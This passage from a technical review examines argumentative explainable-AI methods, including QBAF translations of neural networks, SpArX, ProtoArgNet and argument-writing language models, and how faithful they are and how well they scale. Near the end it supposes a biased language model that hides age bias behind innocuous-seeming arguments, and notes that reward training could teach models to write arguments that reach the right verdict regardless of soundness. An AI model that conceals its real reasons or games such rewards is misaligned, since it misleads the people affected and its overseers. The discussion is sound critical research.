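Influence on these scores ran in more than one direction. Amgoud and two co-authors used Shapley values to score attacks in 2017, and Yin, Potyka and Toni published a method for scoring arguments in QBAFs in 2023. Kampik then worked with Yin, Potyka, Toni and Čyras on a 2024 paper that compared the properties of different scores. In 2025 he and three co-authors from outside CLArg, Filip Naudot, Andreas Brännström and Vicenç Torra, extended the approach to sets of arguments. This is an example of outsiders developing the group's methods further, although Kampik had already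 worked with its members.

In a 2021 paper on fraud in online shopping, Haixiao Chi and four others modified QuAD, a semantics that Toni had helped to devise and the forerunner of DF-QuAD. Toni's group has since used their version, O-QuAD, in its own work on evaluative AI.

### Evaluative AI

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposed evaluative AI in 2023. Most decision-support systems recommend an answer and explain it, and people often accept or reject the recommendation without much thought. An evaluative system would instead present several hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, and let the person choose.

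Yin and colleagues, including Miller, Potyka, Rago and Toni, propose weighted QBAFs as a foundation for such systems. In their medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. The calculation gives antivirals and antibiotics a strength of 0.40 each and a bronchodilator 0.31. A doctor who doubted one of the symptoms could lower its score and see whether the ranking changed. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper reports no trial with doctors.

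An earlier version of evaluative AI, which Miller developed with Thao Le and others, measures how strongly each piece of evidence counts for or against each hypothesis. A QBAF can also represent evidence that undermines other evidence, and hypotheses that affect each other. This is an advantage in medicine, where a diagnosis is both a conclusion drawn from symptoms and a reason for a treatment.

However, the ranking may bring back the problem that Miller wanted to solve. If one treatment scored much higher than the rest, a busy doctor might take it as a recommendation. The paper answers that the ranking expresses the system's preferences, not a final decision, but only a study of doctors could show whether they would use it that way. The proposal also assumes that someone has already built the graph correctly, which Yin and colleagues describe as a core bottleneck. They also recognise that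 letting people challenge the system allows some to submit misleading evidence.

Miller's involvement is good evidence that the group's work interests a prominent researcher in explainable AI, but weaker evidence that the group changed his mind, since he had already co-written a 2019 paper on explanation that used argumentation.

### Applications and users

Kampik and colleagues concluded in 2025 that argumentative XAI was far from any major success in commercial products, public services or other sciences. The most practical application they mention is a system for reporting online fraud to the Dutch police, which AnneMarie Borg and Floris Bex have written about. The system belongs to the Utrecht tradition, so it is stronger evidence for argumentation than for CLArg's influence.

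The group's own applications are mostly trials and prototypes. The QCancer user study, for example, tested explanations rather than putting a new system into use. *Argumentation-based Explainable Recommender System with ARES*, by Felici, De Angelis and colleagues, describes a perfume recommender that Toni developed with researchers in Rome. It learns a person's tastes as rules with exceptions. If someone likes sweet scents but dislikes a perfume that contains sugar, the system keeps the general rule and makes sugar an exception. It shows the rules behind each recommendation, and a language model puts them into ordinary prose.

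Felici and colleagues present these recommendations as fully traceable, but the rules account for only half of a perfume's ranking. The rest depends on factors such as its ratings and how well it matches the request, so an explanation based on the rules alone could leave out the main reason one perfume ranked above another.

The principles behind these calculations may also not be intuitive to most people. Kampik and colleagues complain that researchers often concentrate on the mathematical properties of explanations without asking whether users want them. One principle in the evaluative AI paper is that equally strong evidence for and against a hypothesis should cancel out. A treatment with ten strong arguments on each side would then rank level with an unstudied one that had the same base score. A doctor could reasonably regard the first as controversial and the second as unknown, and want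 to distinguish between them.

Srdjan Vesic, Bruno Yun and Predrag Teovanovic found in 2022 that people followed such principles more closely when they saw the arguments drawn as a graph. This is encouraging for systems that display their graphs, but it also suggests that people do not naturally follow the principles when they only read the arguments. A loan applicant might need some help with the graph before she could use it to challenge the bank.

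## Tests on neural networks and the problem of scale

People can use a graph of a dozen arguments with some help, but a graph that represents a neural network can have thousands or even millions of arguments. This size is the main obstacle to using the group's methods on modern AI. It causes several separate problems, and most of the evidence about them comes from papers by Toni's group and its collaborators.

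### The size of the graph

When Potyka translates an MLP into a weighted QBAF, each neuron becomes an argument. An input neuron's base score is its input value. Any other neuron's base score is the logistic function of its bias, and the logarithm in his formula recovers that bias.

Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1. It receives 0.6 through a weight of 2 and 0.9 through a weight of −1, so it outputs logistic(1.2 − 0.9 − 1) = logistic(−0.7), or about 0.33. In the QBAF, the corresponding argument has a base score of about 0.27, a supporter of strength 0.6 and an attacker of strength 0.9. Its final strength is also about 0.33.

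Ayoobi and colleagues extended the translation to other functions, including ReLU, which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their definition for ReLU is flawed because it also turns negative biases into 0. With a bias of −1 and an incoming total of 2, a neuron outputs 1, but the corresponding argument gets a strength of 2. Storing the bias separately would fix this. The flaw does not affect their faithfulness scores, which compare the outputs of two networks.

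An exact translation does not reduce the size of the network. A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 10 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 1 = 11,100 connections, each of which becomes an attack or a support. Merging the neurons in each hidden layer into 10 clusters would leave 10 × 10 + 10 × 10 + 10 × 1 = 210 connections, which is 98% fewer but still more than most people could follow.

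### Merging neurons that behave alike

SpArX does this merging in four steps:

1. Run the network on a set of inputs and record the output of every hidden neuron.
2. Within each layer, group the neurons whose outputs are similar. The user chooses the number of groups.
3. Replace each group with one neuron. Average the group's biases and incoming weights, and add up its outgoing weights.
4. Translate the smaller network into a QBAF.

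Ayoobi and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs and four hidden neurons. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The hidden neurons give these outputs:

| Inputs (x₀, x₁) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.7 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

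Neurons 1 and 3 respond only to (0, 1), while neurons 2 and 4 respond only to (1, 0). SpArX therefore merges each pair into a cluster, which reduces the number of relations from 12 to 6. In the resulting graph, x₁ supports the first cluster and x₀ attacks it. The reverse is true of the second cluster, and both clusters support the output. A reader can see from the graph that the network learned to detect when exactly one of x₀ and x₁ is 1.

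Merging can also introduce errors. For the input (1, 0), neurons 2 and 4 output 2.3 and 1.5. If their outgoing weights were 0.2 and 0.8, they would add 0.46 + 1.2 = 1.66 to the total at the output. The merged neuron would add 1.9, the average of their outputs multiplied by a combined weight of 1.

To measure such errors, Ayoobi and colleagues added up the squared differences between the outputs of the original network and those of the smaller one, so a perfect score is 0. They compared SpArX with LIME, a popular method that approximates a model near one input with a much simpler model. With 80% of the hidden neurons merged away, SpArX scored 0.07 on a dataset of iris flowers, against 0.32 for LIME. It also did better on a breast cancer dataset (0.016 against 0.162) and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending (0.008 against 0.022).

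Two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal computations, so the researchers also compared the hidden neurons with the clusters that replaced them. On the cancer data, this comparison gave an error of 2.34 for SpArX and 116.20 for HAP, a method designed to compress networks rather than explain them.

The largest test used data on forests and networks with up to five hidden layers of 500 neurons. SpArX's error never exceeded 0.0064, while LIME's was between 0.24 and 0.37. This is good evidence that SpArX stays accurate on larger MLPs, but its explanations did not stay readable. After 80% compression, the largest network still had 100 neurons in each hidden layer. With 54 inputs and 7 outputs, its graph would have 54 × 100 + 4 × 100 × 100 + 100 × 7 = 46,100 relations. LIME's explanations are much shorter, which is part of the reason they are less accurate.

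### Loss of faithfulness

A small graph can reproduce a network's outputs and still misrepresent which parts of the network mattered most. In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks* (2025), Peacock, Mansi and colleagues tested for this by scoring each argument's contribution to the output before and after sparsification. They used four datasets, and networks with one or two hidden layers of 10 to 100 neurons.

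The overall ranking changed little. At 90% sparsification, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was still about 0.82 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. However, only 47% to 75% of the ten highest-scoring arguments stayed in the top ten. The highest figure came from the iris data, where the share rose from 58% at 20% sparsification to 75% at 90%, probably because so few arguments remained that most of them made the top ten. On the other three datasets, about half stayed.

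Peacock and colleagues conclude that sparsification preserves argument scores well. That conclusion seems too generous for heavily sparsified networks, because an explanation usually shows people only the most important arguments. If a doctor saw the ten strongest influences on a diagnosis, about five might not be among the ten strongest in the original network.

The scores for individual attacks and supports were less stable. Even at 20% sparsification, only 25% to 31% of the ten most important relations stayed in the top ten.

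### Computing cost

Peacock and colleagues tested relation scores only on layers of 2 to 10 neurons, because larger networks would have taken too long. They used Shapley values, which depend on a relation's effect in every combination of the others. A graph with 210 relations has 2²¹⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶³, so researchers have to estimate the values. For the argument scores, Peacock and colleagues used gradients, which take much less computation.

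Sparsification can also save time. One way to contest a network's output is to search for new weights that would change the output to a desired value. Peacock and colleagues first searched on the sparsified graph, then used the solution as a starting point for the full graph. For networks with at least 500 connections, this cut the average time by 43% to 87% at 90% sparsification. The second search was still necessary because the solution from the sparsified graph worked by itself in only 10% to 16% of cases. Computing time is therefore a serious problem for some argumentative methods but not all.

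### Arguments without human meaning

A loan applicant cannot dispute neuron 47 in the way she can dispute a statement that she took a career break, even if the neuron appears in a small graph. Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) admitted in *Deep Argumentative Explanations* that such hidden arguments are "basically 'black-boxes'". They worked on a news classifier with 20 filters, which are units that respond to short phrases. To give each filter a meaning, they displayed a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most.

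They tested these explanations on 72 people online, few of whom knew much about machine learning. When participants saw a word cloud and had to choose the matching news category, over 97% of their answers were ones the filter strongly supported. Matching a new phrase to a word cloud was harder, but participants were right 65.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Participants also rated the explanations as giving more insight into the network than those from LIME or SHAP, another popular method that scores each input's contribution. They trusted them more than SHAP's explanations, but not significantly more than LIME's. This is encouraging early evidence, but the researchers used only articles that the network had classified with over 95% confidence, and people may need explanations most when a network is unsure or wrong.

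The same paper shows how quickly the graphs grow. One graph for VGG16, an image network, had 1,472,224 arguments. The display showed only 8 of the 512 filters in the layer it covered.

Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2025), in *ProtoArgNet*, instead built an image classifier around recognisable parts. ResNet-50, a standard image network, first turns a photo into a 7 × 7 grid of features. The system compares each cell with 1,024 prototypes, which represent patches of training images, such as a bird's beak. A component similar to an MLP then combines the matches and marks the regions that support or attack each class. A bird's head might support "Baird's sparrow" while its tail attacks that class.

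ProtoArgNet was more accurate than eight other prototype-based classifiers on all four datasets:

| Dataset | ProtoArgNet | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 85.4% | 83.6% |
| Cars | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Brain scans | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Arrangements of shapes | 99.8% | 50.6% |

The other classifiers performed close to chance on the last dataset because they detected which shapes were present but not their positions. The researchers had adapted this dataset to require information about position, so the large gap demonstrates the ability to use position rather than a general advantage. They also merged the argumentative component's 400 hidden units into 24, which reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

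These results show that an image classifier can include an argumentative component without losing accuracy. However, the argument graph starts only after ResNet-50 has processed the photo, so it cannot explain why the network treats a patch as similar to a beak. Ayoobi and colleagues also acknowledge that some prototypes may mean nothing to people.

### Few tests on large language models

Potyka's translation does not carry over directly to language models, which are transformers. An MLP's weights are the same for every input, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism recalculates for each input how strongly each word influences the others. Language models are also much larger. Even small ones have billions of connections, while the largest network in the SpArX experiments had about a million.

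Some other rigorous methods are also hard to scale. Explanations that come with a mathematical proof, for example, depend on verification techniques, which *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes as still limited for state-of-the-art models. Less formal methods have been applied to larger models. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model.

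The group has since tried its ideas on transformers. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) studied three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters as they classified statements as true or false. It kept the argument graph small by using only the last five or six tokens (words or parts of words) of the prompt. Each argument is the model's internal state for one of these tokens at one layer, excluding the last layer. A standard technique estimates whether that state leans towards "True" or "False". Connected arguments support each other if they lean the same way, and otherwise one attacks the other.

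The verdict calculated from the graph matched the model's own answer 96.6% of the time for Llama-13B, compared with 90.0% for a simple average of the same states. For Mistral-7B, the graph was barely better than a majority vote, at 92.4% against 92.3%. Agreement with Llama-8B was lower, at 83.6%.

This only slightly weakens the criticism that nobody has tested argumentative explanations on transformers. The researchers chose the graph's connections themselves rather than extracting them from the model, and agreement fell when they tried denser ones, so a matching verdict is weak evidence that the model reasoned as the graph represents. Chen and colleagues also concede that their method is not significantly more faithful than simpler ones. All three models are small by the standards of 2026.

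### Letting a language model write the arguments

The group's other approach to the problem of scale is to avoid translating the network. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) have a language model write the arguments and then calculate the verdict separately. The graph stays the same size however large the model is, and its arguments are ordinary sentences.

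Given a claim, the language model writes one argument for it and one against. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those, which makes seven arguments including the claim. The model then gives each argument other than the claim a confidence score, which serves as its base score. The claim's base score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's confidence in it. The DF-QuAD semantics calculates the claim's final strength, and the system answers "True" if this is above 0.5.

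One of their examples is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. If the claim started at a neutral 0.5, DF-QuAD would give it a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The paper gives 0.75, which would require a starting score of about 0.71. Most of the confidence in the verdict would then come from the model's initial score for the claim rather than from the two arguments.

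The accuracy results follow the same pattern. Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on 500 claims from each of three datasets, and an eighth, GPT-4o, on the medical claims only. The table gives some of the results for the three-argument version. "Chain of thought" means the model reasons in steps before it answers.

| Model and type of claim | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Confidence score alone | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments and confidence score |
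|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, strategic reasoning | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 85% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably with chain of thought, which is fair for the last column. But the arguments seem to contribute little to accuracy. Across all 22 combinations of model and dataset, adding them to the confidence score changed accuracy by at most four percentage points, and by almost nothing on average. With a neutral starting score, the method was less accurate than the confidence score alone in 20 of the 22. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well write and judge arguments better.

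Among later systems that develop this design, *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several language models. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) always gives the claim a starting score of 0.5, so the model's initial estimate can no longer settle the verdict directly. The model can write any number of arguments for and against the claim, and the system can answer "Uncertain" as well as "True" or "False". The researchers also train the model to write arguments, using rewards based on the gradual semantics. This training addresses the weakness in the 2024 results, but it could also teach a model to write arguments that produce the right verdict whether or not they are sound.

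### What the explanations are faithful to

Yin and colleagues describe explanations from intrinsically argumentative systems as "by definition faithful". Freedman and colleagues make a similar claim and compare their graphs to a decision tree, whose rules explain its decisions because it uses nothing else. The claim is correct for the final calculation, because the verdict depends only on the arguments, their relations and their scores, all of which the user can see.

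However, the language model that produced those arguments and scores is as opaque as before. Suppose an employer uses such a system to assess the claim that an older applicant would do a job well, and the language model is biased against older people. It might write that her skills are out of date and give this argument a score of 0.9, without mentioning her age. The graph would correctly show that the argument lowered her rating, but not that the model wrote it or scored it so highly because of her age.

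Freedman and colleagues criticise chain of thought because the reasons a model gives may not reflect how it reached its answer. The same criticism applies to the arguments in their own system. Their system still has one advantage, which is that the final answer in a QBAF always follows from the stated arguments, while in chain of thought it may not. A manager who knew that the applicant's skills were up to date could lower the score of the argument that they were outdated, and the rating would rise.

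Researchers could test the broader claim by changing the applicant's age and leaving everything else the same. If the scores changed but no argument mentioned age, the explanation would be faithful to the calculation but not to the language model. The main experiments by Freedman and colleagues measured accuracy instead.
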